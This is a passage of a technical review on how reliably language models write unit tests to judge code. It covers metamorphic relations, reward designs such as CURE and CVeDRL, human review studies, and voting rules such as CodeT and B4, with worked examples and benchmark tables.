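A slow solution doesn't protect against a misread specification. If a judge misinterprets "median" as the average of the two middle values, its solution will compute that average, and the expected output will be wrong for nearly every even-length input. A slow solution is also limited to fairly small inputs, so the tests can miss bugs that appear only on large ones.

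A judge can sometimes avoid working out the expected output by checking properties that every correct output must have. For example, the lower median must be an element of the list. Candidate C returns 2.5 for [1,2,3,4], which isn't in the list, so C is wrong. On lists of ordinary whole numbers, this check catches every mistake C makes, because the average of two different middle values lies strictly between them and can't be in the list.

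B passes that check because it always returns an element of its input. But reordering a list must not change its median, and B returns 2 for [1,2,3] but 1 for [3,1,2]. A rule that relates the outputs of two runs is called a *metamorphic relation*, and the judge can apply it without knowing the correct output of either run.

These two properties still don't establish correctness, because a function that returns the smallest element satisfies both. Properties can also be too strict. Liang and colleagues illustrate both problems with a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the order of the result misses a program that alters the original list. A test that requires a particular order for items with equal sorting keys rejects correct programs, unless the specification requires that order.

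### Whether tests are harder to write than code

Lin and colleagues compared how well Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, writes code and tests for MBPP problems. They ran the model's code on the reference tests and its tests on the reference solutions.

| What the model wrote | Passed completely (%) | Average share of tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Tests | 18.6 | 37.6 |
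| Tests, with reasoning | 19.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests, with voting | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Tests, with reasoning and voting | 31.4 | 47.6 |

The model wrote a fully correct program about twice as often as a fully correct set of tests. This comparison somewhat understates the quality of the tests, because one wrong expected output makes the whole set count as incorrect. In the last column the gap is much smaller, and with reasoning and voting together the tests score higher than the programs.

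The improved tests were still not good enough to choose between programs. When Lin and colleagues sampled several programs per problem and used these tests to rank them, 35.0% of the selected programs were correct, compared with 38.6% when the model gave a single answer. Part of the drop may come from the sampling, because the single answer used the model's most likely output at each step.

Tests are sometimes easier to write than code, though. Wang and colleagues measured how often individual tests were correct when the model chose its own inputs. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got 72.8% of tests and 76.3% of programs right. On harder problems from the contest site Codeforces, it got 20.7% of tests and 7.3% of programs right. A program has to handle every input, while a test needs the answer for just one, which the model can choose to be small enough to work through step by step.

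### Inputs that expose bugs and outputs that are right

A model that always picks easy inputs will write correct tests that expose few bugs. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) studied this tradeoff using 170 faulty programs that passed between 50% and 95% of their reference tests. They counted how often a test's input exposed the bug, how often its expected output was right, and how often both were true.

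The models either wrote tests from the specification alone or were shown the faulty program and asked to write tests that would make it fail. Prasad and colleagues developed the training method UTGen.

| Model | Method | Input exposes the bug (%) | Expected output right (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Specification only | 26.3 | 57.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Faulty program shown | 39.8 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
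| Qwen2.5 7B | After UTGen training | 42.0 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Specification only | 25.3 | 47.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Faulty program shown | 52.0 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | After UTGen training | 56.1 | 59.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | Specification only | 23.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | Faulty program shown | 54.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

When shown the faulty program, the 7B model found more inputs that exposed the bug but also got many more expected outputs wrong, so the share of useful tests barely rose. The 32B model and GPT-4o found about twice as many such inputs without losing accuracy. The trade-off between exposing bugs and getting outputs right seems to depend on how well a model can work out difficult outputs, and it may be smaller still in current frontier models, which are much stronger. But even GPT-4o wrote a useful test for these subtle bugs only a third of the time.

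Voting matters more when the inputs are difficult. Prasad and colleagues took eight votes on each expected output and discarded the test if no answer won more than half. They had Qwen2.5 7B use the tests to repair 325 faulty programs. Without voting, the share it repaired fell from 37.5% to 26.2% with UTGen's tests, but only from 34.8% to 30.8% with tests written from the specification alone.

### Training on correct code or on agreement

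UTGen creates training examples from problems that already have a correct solution:

1. A model changes the correct solution to introduce a bug.
2. The model proposes inputs, and the researchers keep those on which the correct and faulty programs return different results.
3. The correct program supplies the expected output.
4. The model writes an explanation of why that output is right, and the explanation becomes the reasoning that precedes the answer in the training example.

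UTGen trains a model, given only the specification and the faulty program, to write an input that exposes the bug and then reason through to the right output. Its tests also helped choose among candidate programs. Qwen2.5 7B wrote ten solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The solution that passed the most UTGen tests was correct 88.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the solution picked by an 8B model trained to score answers.

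Lin and colleagues' system, Sol-Ver, doesn't need correct solutions. One model writes both programs and tests, and if at least one program passes every test for a problem, the system treats that program and those tests as correct. The model trains on these examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. For a test, the worse answer is a different expected output that the model produced for the same input during voting.

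After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at predicting expected outputs rose from 42.7% to 51.8% on MBPP and from 20.1% to 41.5% on LiveCodeBench. The rate at which its tests accepted incorrect programs fell from 12.8% to 9.6% on MBPP. However, a program and a test can agree because both contain the same mistake. The system also left out many of the harder problems, because only 45% of problems in the first round had any program that passed all their tests.

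### CURE and the reward for telling programs apart

Wang and colleagues' system, CURE, uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write both programs and tests. It rewards tests that help rank correct programs above incorrect ones. The overall goal is high *reward precision*, the probability that a correct program passes more of the self-written tests than an incorrect one does.

Suppose one program is correct and another is incorrect. Let p be the probability that a self-written test is correct, a the probability that the incorrect program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes a wrong test. Wang and colleagues assume that the correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

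For each test, let X be 1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the incorrect program passes, and 0 if they get the same result. X is 1 when the test is correct and catches the incorrect program, which has probability p(1 − a). X is −1 when the test is wrong and the incorrect program happens to pass it, which has probability (1 − p)b. The average value of X is therefore

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

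With m tests, the correct program wins if the m values of X add up to more than zero. If the tests are independent, their average approaches μ as m grows. Reward precision therefore approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a guarantee for a finite number of tests when μ is positive:

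reward precision ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²m/8)

This is Wang and colleagues' version. The standard form of the inequality for values between −1 and 1 gives a stronger guarantee, with 2 in place of 8.

A test writer can thus be useful even if most of its tests are wrong. If p is 0.4, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, μ is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, which is positive. This works because correct and incorrect programs alike tend to fail a wrong test, since an incorrect program seldom makes exactly the same mistake as the test. When the output is yes or no, b is much higher, because any program that answers the input incorrectly will pass the wrong test.

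The median example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose half the tests use even-length lists with two different middle values, and the judge mistakenly averages those values in a fraction e of those tests. When A competes against C, μ is (1 − e)/2 − e/2, or 1/2 − e. If e exceeds 1/2, μ is negative and every additional test makes C more likely to win. The assumption of independence is also doubtful here, because a judge that misreads the specification once may misread it the same way in all its tests.

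CURE turns μ into a reward for each test. During training, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, and reference tests determine which programs are correct. If all the correct programs pass a self-written test, its reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it. Otherwise, it gets a penalty equal to the number of incorrect programs that pass it. Suppose 5 programs are correct and 11 are incorrect. A test's reward is 8 if all 5 correct programs pass it and 8 incorrect ones fail it, and −3 if a correct program fails it and 3 incorrect ones pass it.

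A wrong test that every program fails scores zero, the same as a correct test that every program passes. This scoring makes sense when the judge has to choose the best program, because neither test changes the ranking. But when the judge has to accept or reject a single program, the wrong test makes it reject a correct one.

Training on 4,500 contest problems raised the 14B model's test accuracy from 35.7% to 81.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 20.7% to 82.3% on Codeforces problems. When the model picked the best of 16 programs, its success rate on Codeforces problems rose from 12.5% to 25.9%, partly because it also wrote better programs. To separate out the effect of better tests, Wang and colleagues had a 4B model trained with CURE write tests for programs by GPT-4o-mini. Selecting programs with these tests instead of GPT-4o-mini's own raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. For the stronger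 GPT-4.1-mini, the improvement was only 1.8 points.

CURE's reward worked better than a simpler one that gave a test 1 point if all the correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise. Incorrect programs passed 36.5% of the correct tests and 9.1% of the wrong ones with CURE's reward, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% with the simpler reward.

Wang and colleagues describe CURE as training without ground-truth code, but Liang and colleagues point out that it still needs reference tests to label the programs, so it can't use tasks that have no tests.

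### CVeDRL and the reward for coverage

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a test writer with only 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply on every candidate. During training, the model sees a problem with a correct solution and writes a test suite. In the basic version, the reward has two parts:

- The model earns 1 point if its answer has the required format, including a proper test class, and loses 1 point if it doesn't.
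- If the format is right, the system runs the suite on the solution. The model loses 2 points if the suite crashes and 1.5 if an expected output is wrong. If the suite passes, it earns its branch coverage, the share of the code's branches that the tests run, as a number from 0 to 1.

With this reward, the model mostly wrote tests for ordinary cases and neglected the rare branches. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the coverage c with (e^(αc) − 1)/(e^α − 1), where α controls how strongly the reward favours high coverage. If α is 3, for example, 50% coverage earns 0.18, 90% earns 0.73 and full coverage earns 1, so going from 90% to 100% adds more reward than going from 0 to 50%.

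They also adjusted the reward for the difficulty of the code. The difficulty score D, between 0 and 1, combines two standard measures, one based on the variety and repetition of operators and operands and the other an estimate of how hard the code is to maintain. A passing suite has its reward multiplied by 1 + D and a wrong expected output is penalized by 2 − D, so greater difficulty increases the reward for success and reduces the penalty for failure.

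Correct solutions passed the trained model's test suites 85.9% of the time on HumanEval+, compared with 34.5% for the same small model before training and 80.8% for GPT-4o. On MBPP+, the pass rate was 83.7% for the trained model, 40.3% before training and 66.1% for GPT-4o. Adding the difficulty adjustment to the format requirement mostly improved the pass rate, while the new coverage formula mostly improved coverage.

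The comparison with GPT-4o needs some care because CVeDRL's suites had fewer chances to be wrong. On HumanEval+, they averaged 2.4 assertions, or individual checks, while GPT-4o's averaged 5.4. If a suite passes only when every assertion holds, and errors are independent, these figures imply that about 94% of CVeDRL's assertions were right, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's. The same calculation puts CVeDRL slightly ahead on MBPP+.

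CVeDRL's tests did help choose between programs. On MBPP+, selecting among GPT-4o-mini's programs at random gave 71.3% accuracy. Selecting with CVeDRL's tests gave 76.9%, and selecting with tests from CodeRM, an 8B test writer, gave 75.2%. CVeDRL's reported speed advantage over CodeRM of more than 20 times is in tokens per second *per parameter*. By average latency, it was about 2.7 times as fast.

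Shi and colleagues use a formula for how accurate the assertions must be to justify rewarding coverage. As the number of test suites grows, the required accuracy approaches 1/(1 + c), where c is the average branch coverage. With full coverage, more than half the assertions must be right, and with 50% coverage, more than two thirds. CURE's condition that μ be positive gives the same threshold if b is 1 and c equals 1 − a, which is the probability that a correct test catches an incorrect program.

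But a test can run a branch without catching a bug in it. In the median example, the input [1,2,3] runs all the code in all three candidates and catches neither bug. CVeDRL's training also rewards tests that the supplied program passes, which is appropriate only because that program is correct.

### Discarding bad tests before judging

Some tests are unusable whatever their expected output, and a judge can remove many of these automatically. Malformed tests are the easiest to find, because a parser can reject them before anything runs. Wang and colleagues designed their prompts to reduce formatting errors, but their system still couldn't parse 9% of the tests from Qwen2.5-7B and 1% of those from the 14B model.

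A well-formed test can still have an input that the specification rules out. The median function only has to work for non-empty lists, but a judge might try an empty one as an edge case. Candidate A would crash, and the judge might mark it as wrong even though it is correct. The judge can prevent this by writing a separate function that checks whether an input is allowed, but if it has misread the specification, that function may be wrong too.

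When the judge counts how many tests each candidate passes, a repeated test gets extra weight. Prasad and colleagues remove duplicates before counting. Near-duplicates are harder to recognise. For example, the inputs [3,1,2] and [30,10,20] differ but test almost the same thing.

An unstable test gives different results on different runs, perhaps because it depends on the date, a random number or the speed of the computer. Running each test several times will reveal many of these. But if the result changes for only one candidate, the cause may be a bug in that candidate, so the judge should investigate before discarding the test.

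TestGen-LLM adds tests to existing software and keeps only those that pass, give stable results and increase coverage. A judge can use the same stability check, but it shouldn't require tests to pass on the code it is judging, because that would remove the tests that find bugs. Repairing tests carries a similar risk. Adding a missing import is harmless, but if the judge copies the candidate's output into a failing test as the expected output, the test will pass even when the code is wrong.

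ConVerTest also filters out tests with wrong expected outputs. The model writes several solutions, then questions and revises each one. The system runs all the tests on all the solutions, selects the solution with the strongest combined support from the tests and the other solutions, and discards every test that this solution fails. On BigCodeBench-Hard, this raised the share of valid tests from 72% to 86% for GPT-5-mini and from 51% to 90% for Gemma, while keeping 95% and 90% of the valid tests, respectively. The filter can still discard a correct test if the selected solution is wrong on that input, and that test may be the only one that would have exposed the bug.

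## How often self-written tests are wrong or too weak

The best models of 2026 write nearly all their tests correctly when given a clear specification, but those tests miss about half the faults researchers plant to check them. Smaller and older models also get many expected outputs wrong. Error rates differ a lot between studies, partly because researchers measure different things.

### What each measure leaves out

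| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Share of tests with the correct expected output | Whether the tests would catch a bug |
| Code coverage | Share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run | Whether the expected outputs are right, and whether a bug on those lines would make a test fail |
| Mutation score | Share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch | Faults unlike the planted ones |
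| False rejection rate | Share of correct programs that the suite rejects | Incorrect programs that get through |
| False acceptance rate | Share of incorrect programs that the suite accepts | Correct programs that the suite rejects |

To measure test accuracy, researchers usually run the tests on a reference solution and count each test it passes as correct. For the mutation score, they create *mutants*, which are copies of a correct program with a fault planted in each.

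For the correct median function in the earlier example, the two correct tests, on [1,2,3] and [3,1,2], have 100% accuracy and 100% coverage. Suppose one mutant skips the sorting and another uses position n//2 instead of (n-1)//2. The test on [3,1,2] catches the missing sort, but neither test catches the wrong position, because the two formulas differ only for lists of even length. So the mutation score is 50%.

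The score depends on which faults the researchers choose, whether they use mutants or real incorrect programs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) compares several ways of choosing the incorrect programs for 100 problems. One method of generating tests scored nearly 100% on the full collection of incorrect programs, but just over 50% on a smaller set representing distinct kinds of error. A large collection probably contains many programs that fail in the same obvious way, which makes a weak suite look strong.

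Some papers use "false positive rate" to mean the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, instead of the share of incorrect programs that the suite accepts. The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many of the tested programs are correct. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. If 800 out of 1,000 programs are correct, the suite accepts 820, and 20 of those (2.4%) are wrong. If only 200 are correct, it accepts 280, and 80 of those (29%) are wrong. Anyone correcting a benchmark score for test errors has to know which rate a paper reports.

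### What frontier models achieve

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had six coding agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source applications, such as text processors and file utilities. The agents saw only a specification, typically about 5,600 words long. The researchers planted an average of 74 faults per application, each violating a single requirement. They also had the agents build the applications from the same specifications and ran the reference tests on those builds.

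| Model | Tests correct (%) | Planted faults caught (%) | Reference tests passed by the model's own application (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1 | 55.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1 | 28.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 19.3 | 65.4 |

The tests often left out the combination of inputs that would have exposed the fault. In one application, a command had to accept several file paths, and the planted fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one path and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two and caught it. Wrong expected outputs were not the main problem. Mutation scores stayed the same when the researchers also gave agents the working application, which let them look up the right outputs.

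Sol's suites were also about a fifth the size of the reference suites. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost.

The mutation score of 55.5% may understate how often a judge would reject incorrect applications, because the researchers deliberately made the faults narrow. For 73% of the faults, only one reference test failed. An ordinary incorrect program may violate several requirements. If it had three such faults, and the tests had an independent 55.5% chance of catching each, they would miss all three about 9% of the time.

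Even when most tests are right, a judge can reject a correct program. If 3.9% of tests are wrong, as with Claude Opus 5, a suite of 600 tests contains about 23 wrong ones, so a judge that required a program to pass them all would reject a correct application. Egashira and colleagues removed wrong tests before computing the mutation score, but they needed the reference application to identify them.

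Accuracy would probably be lower with ordinary specifications. The developers' own documentation was too vague for this experiment, so Egashira and colleagues wrote new specifications and revised them until they attributed fewer than 5% of the test failures to the specification. People who ask a model for code rarely specify it this carefully.

### Cohere's human study

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere, contains the most detailed human review of model-written tests. The review covered 300 Python programs from their pipeline for generating training data, of which 200 had passed their model-written tests and 100 had failed. The tests came from the Minimal prompt, the simplest of the three described earlier, which asks for at least three tests. The pipeline's default model was DeepSeek-V3, which is now old.

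Junior programming experts labelled each set of tests for correctness and completeness, then wrote additional tests, with instructions to cover edge cases and error handling. They saw the task description and the existing tests but not the program. Two senior experts reviewed the juniors' tests and corrected or extended them. The researchers then ran each program on the model's tests, the juniors' tests and the seniors' tests.

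The experts considered 21% of the test sets correct and complete and another 53.6% correct but incomplete, so incomplete test sets were more common than incorrect ones. These percentages exclude 27 samples the experts were unsure about.

To compare the verdicts, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of programs on which two sets of tests give the same verdict, and p_e is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated. For example, if each set accepts two thirds of the programs, unrelated verdicts would agree about 56% of the time. In that case, 56% agreement gives a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

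The model's tests agreed with the expert tests only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.07), while junior and senior experts largely agreed with each other (kappa = 0.77). Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests.

If the 0.07 and the 49% describe the same verdicts on all 300 programs, then about 57% of the programs that passed the model's tests also passed the experts' tests, compared with 49% of those that failed the model's tests. The model's verdict would then be almost useless for predicting the experts' verdict.

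The 49% is a share of rejected programs, not a false rejection rate. On the same assumption, the model's tests rejected 49 of the about 162 programs that passed the experts' tests, a false rejection rate of about 30%. This rate still depends on the researchers' choice of two passing programs for every failing one.

The Cohere researchers conclude that their pipeline discards many valid programs. This is plausible, but passing the juniors' tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. Even for the model's test sets that the experts had confirmed as correct, kappa was only 0.09. Wrong expected outputs can't explain that disagreement, so some of the model's test sets must have been too weak, or some of the experts' tests missed bugs or demanded error handling that the task description didn't mention.

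The study is therefore good evidence that a few tests generated with a simple prompt are a poor way to judge code. It doesn't show how often a current model with a better prompt would be wrong.

### Human faults and model faults

Tests can also look stronger than they are when they are evaluated on bugs written by models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human programmers' bugs much more often than models' bugs. The human errors were also much more varied than the models' errors, which clustered tightly. If a judge checks code written by people, a false acceptance rate measured on model-written bugs will probably be too low.

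Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 contest problems, with about 37 incorrect human submissions each on average. They had DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models write 50 tests per problem, then checked the tests against a correct solution. Only a small share of the tests were valid. The test suites often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and they caught all of them for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily.

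Their remedy, SAGA, uses human submissions to guide the model:

1. The model studies ten correct solutions to a problem and works out which constraints and special cases they handle.
2. It compares failed submissions with the same users' corrected versions to find inputs on which they differ.
3. It writes short programs that generate test inputs, along with code to check that the inputs are allowed.
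4. A correct solution computes the expected outputs.

The table compares SAGA with other methods on 270 recent problems, using 50 tests per problem. TestChain is an earlier method in which a model writes the tests without using human submissions.

| Method | Incorrect submissions caught (%) | Problems with every incorrect submission caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.31 | 11.88 |
| Random inputs, outputs from a correct solution | 81.07 | 16.72 |
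| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.00 | 26.05 |
| SAGA, failed and corrected pairs only | 88.16 | 26.67 |
| SAGA, both | 90.62 | 32.58 |

A judge can't use SAGA without changes on a new task, because the judge has neither the human submissions nor the correct solution that SAGA needs. Even with both, SAGA let through at least one known incorrect submission on two thirds of the problems.

Ma and colleagues also explain why adding more random tests eventually stops helping. If tests tend to catch the same bugs, n tests are worth only about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between tests. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so the chance of catching a given incorrect program approaches

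1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

where p is the average chance that one test catches it. Suppose p is 20% and ρ is 0.1. Fifty independent tests would almost certainly catch the program, but fifty correlated ones catch it about 85% of the time, and no number of them does better than about 89%. This is an approximation, but it fits their experiments, in which detection levelled off well below 100%. More tests of the same kind will not fix a weak suite if none of them uses, say, an even-length list.

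### Whether a judge can spot a wrong test

A judge could tolerate many wrong tests if it recognised them afterwards. The best evidence on whether judges can do this is the test-judging task in *CodeJudgeBench*, where the judge picks which of two tests is correct and guessing would score 50%.

Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, picking the correct test in 79.5% of 840 pairs, followed by Claude-4-Sonnet at 77.3%. If Gemini guessed whenever it didn't recognise the correct test, it recognised the correct test in about 59% of pairs. Models that don't reason at length did little better than chance. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, for example, scored 53.2%. Qwen3-8B picked the correct program in 71.2% of code pairs but the correct test in only 54.1% of test pairs. The researchers suggest that judging tests is harder because the judge has only the problem statement to go on, with no code or error message.

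Checking its own tests is in some ways even harder for a judge than the benchmark task. In the benchmark, the judge can rely on exactly one test in each pair being wrong, but when it reviews ten tests of its own, any number of them could be wrong. The two tests in a pair also have different inputs, so a judge may score above chance just by picking the one with the easier input. The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, though, and current ones probably do better.

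### Functions from real projects

Contest problems have precise specifications, but many functions in real software don't. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ULT, a set of 3,909 Python functions from public code. The set includes only functions with many branches and excludes those whose tests were found in a large public code collection, because models may have memorised such tests. Given each function's source code, twelve open models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters wrote five tests one after another.

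| Test set | Tests correct (%) | Branches covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ULT | 12.57 | 30.22 |
| ULT plus functions with public tests | 44.45 | 40.07 |
| TestEval, functions from contest-style problems | 51.93 | 82.04 |

The abstract gives the accuracy on ULT as 41.32%, but in the detailed results no model got more than 22% of its tests right.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two rows to memorisation. Memorisation may explain much of the gap, but functions with public tests may also come from better-maintained projects and be easier to understand.

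These results give reason for caution about small models and complicated code, but they don't apply directly to a judge. A test counted as correct if the existing function passed it, so a test that exposed a real bug in the function would have counted as wrong. A judge must instead derive the expected output from what the function should do. In ULT, the models could see the code and still usually failed to predict its output.

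### How often reference tests err

The tests that come with benchmarks contain errors too, so self-written tests can be as good without being perfect. Ma and colleagues compared LiveCodeBench's tests with SAGA's on 101 problems, using 40 tests for each. LiveCodeBench's tests accepted 21.15% of the incorrect human submissions, while SAGA's accepted 6.56%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures how well models repair code, cites Ma and colleagues for a false positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, based on 101 examples, but that number seems to be the one for SAGA's tests.

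In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, researchers checked the paper's own test suites by submitting 216 repaired programs to the contest site LeetCode. The programs had all passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the original solution. LeetCode rejected four of them (1.85%). Ma and colleagues did a similar check on programs that models had written from scratch and that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of these on medium problems and 40% on hard ones. The repaired programs probably did so much better because they started out nearly correct. Both checks measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so neither result is comparable with the 21%.

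Efforts to make reference tests stricter have often made them reject correct programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems, with extra tests made by altering existing inputs. An altered input was kept only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. Together with other filtering, this cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) later found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some of the solutions listed as correct fail the tests. One cause is altered inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the statement promises a positive integer.

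*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the same trade-off. Adding generated tests reduced the average false acceptance rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but for 134 of 257 problems the new tests also rejected some solutions believed to be correct. The researchers later removed some of these problems.

Expert-written tests can wrongly reject correct code more often than model-written ones. In *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on security fixes to existing software, human-written suites wrongly failed secure code 106 times and wrongly passed insecure code 30 times, compared with 18 and 25 times for generated suites. Many of the errors came from tests written to fit one particular fix.

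With some help, coding agents can now write tests that nearly match the official tests of contest sites, which are among the most reliable. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, gave five agents the statements of 106 AtCoder problems and one human solution to each, and asked for inputs likely to expose bugs. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the logic bugs, compared with 93.6% for the official tests and about 83% for random inputs.

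The agents also found bugs that the official tests had missed. Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed faults in 589 (2.9%) of 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. Together, the five agents exposed faults in 906.

Most of the help was with the expected outputs, which came from eight human solutions that AtCoder had accepted. Even these outputs were sometimes wrong. When Xie and colleagues checked Codex's findings against 80 accepted solutions, they withdrew 125 of them because most of the solutions agreed with the program Codex had called wrong. Of those 125, 123 came from a single problem. Across all five agents, they also dropped 1,094 submissions because every input that made them fail violated the problem's rules. A judge working alone would need to catch both kinds of mistake without accepted solutions to consult.

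## Turning test results into a verdict

The simplest way for a judge to reach a verdict is to reject any program that fails a test, but this works badly when some of the tests are wrong. Most methods therefore tolerate a few failures or compare several candidate programs.

### Setting a threshold for one candidate

Suppose a judge has one candidate program and ten self-written tests, each correct with probability 0.9. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. An incorrect program passes a correct test with probability 0.6, because many inputs don't trigger its bug, and passes a wrong test with probability 0.05.

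A correct program then passes any given test with probability 0.9, and an incorrect one with probability

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545

If the tests are independent and the judge requires a program to pass all ten, it accepts a correct program with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and an incorrect one with probability 0.545^10, or 0.2%. If it requires at least eight passes, the probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of exactly eight, nine and ten passes. That is 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930 for a correct program and 0.0725 + 0.0193 + 0.0023 = 0.0941 for an incorrect one.

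| Passes required | Correct programs accepted (%) | Incorrect programs accepted (%) | Accepted programs that are correct, if half of all programs are (%) | Same, if a tenth of all programs are (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 0.2 | 99 | 94 |
| 9 | 74 | 2 | 97 | 79 |
| 8 | 93 | 9 | 91 | 52 |
| 7 | 99 | 26 | 79 | 30 |

Requiring eight passes seems sensible when half the programs are correct, but when only a tenth are correct, nearly half of the accepted programs are wrong. The strictest rule's low yield might be acceptable to someone collecting training data, but probably not to someone checking a single program.

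More tests would help a lot if they were independent. With 50 tests and a threshold of 38 passes, the judge would accept 99.9% of correct programs and 0.1% of incorrect ones.

A judge should recheck any test the candidate fails. With the same numbers, only 10% of all tests are wrong, but if half of all programs are correct, about 35% of *failed* tests are wrong, because correct programs fail only wrong tests. The judge may therefore learn more by working out the expected output again than by writing another test.

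In practice, a judge's tests are not independent, because one misreading of the specification can make many of them wrong at once. A program with a narrow bug also tends to pass nearly all the tests or fail several similar ones, depending on whether the tests include the kind of input that triggers the bug.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judge misreads the specification 10% of the time and then gets every test wrong, and otherwise gets every test right. An incorrect program passes all the correct tests with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails them all. If the tests are wrong, it passes them all with probability 0.05 and otherwise fails them all. Each test taken alone behaves as before, but the judge now accepts 90% of correct programs and 54.5% of incorrect ones, whatever the threshold. Real test suites fall between this case and the one in the table, so the table is too optimistic.

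The pass probabilities also differ from task to task. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) measured them for five models on HumanEval. On most problems, incorrect programs almost never passed wrong tests, but their chance of passing a correct test was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. If a subtle bug lets a program pass 95% of correct tests, the eight-out-of-ten rule accepts it about 85% of the time.

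### Three rules for choosing among several candidates

With several candidates, the judge can use the whole pass matrix and look for programs and tests that support each other. Three rules do this in different ways:

- *Counting passes*, or MaxPass, picks the program that passes the most tests.
- *CodeT*, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced, first groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group and the tests it passes form a *consensus set*. The rule multiplies the number of programs in the set by the number of tests, and picks a program from the set with the highest product.
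- *B4* also works with consensus sets, but estimates how probable it is that each set is the correct one.

Chen, Hong and colleagues illustrate the rules with four programs that should add two numbers. Five tests are available, and the last two are wrong.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
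| 2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 3 (incorrect) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| 4 (incorrect) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

Counting passes picks program 3, which is incorrect. CodeT gives the first two programs a score of 2 × 3 = 6, program 3 a score of 1 × 4 = 4 and program 4 a score of 1 × 2 = 2, so it picks one of the two correct programs. In ConVerTest, the test-writing system described earlier, Taherkhani and colleagues give agreement less weight by multiplying the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs. The correct programs still score highest, but their 4.24 is only slightly above program 3's 4.

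B4 takes each consensus set in turn and supposes that its programs and tests are correct and that everything else is wrong. It then calculates how well this fits the matrix:

score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1)

Here x of the N programs and y of the M tests are assumed to be correct. The programs assumed to be incorrect have m₁ results on correct tests, n₁ of them passes, and m₀ results on wrong tests, n₀ of them passes. B is the Beta function, which for positive whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. A large β penalises any set that would require incorrect programs to pass many wrong tests, and a large α favours sets with many programs and tests.

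If the first two programs are the correct ones, the other two pass three of their six runs on correct tests and three of their four runs on wrong ones. With α and β both 10, the score is

B(4, 4) × B(4, 11) × B(12, 3) × B(13, 3) = 1.20 × 10⁻¹²

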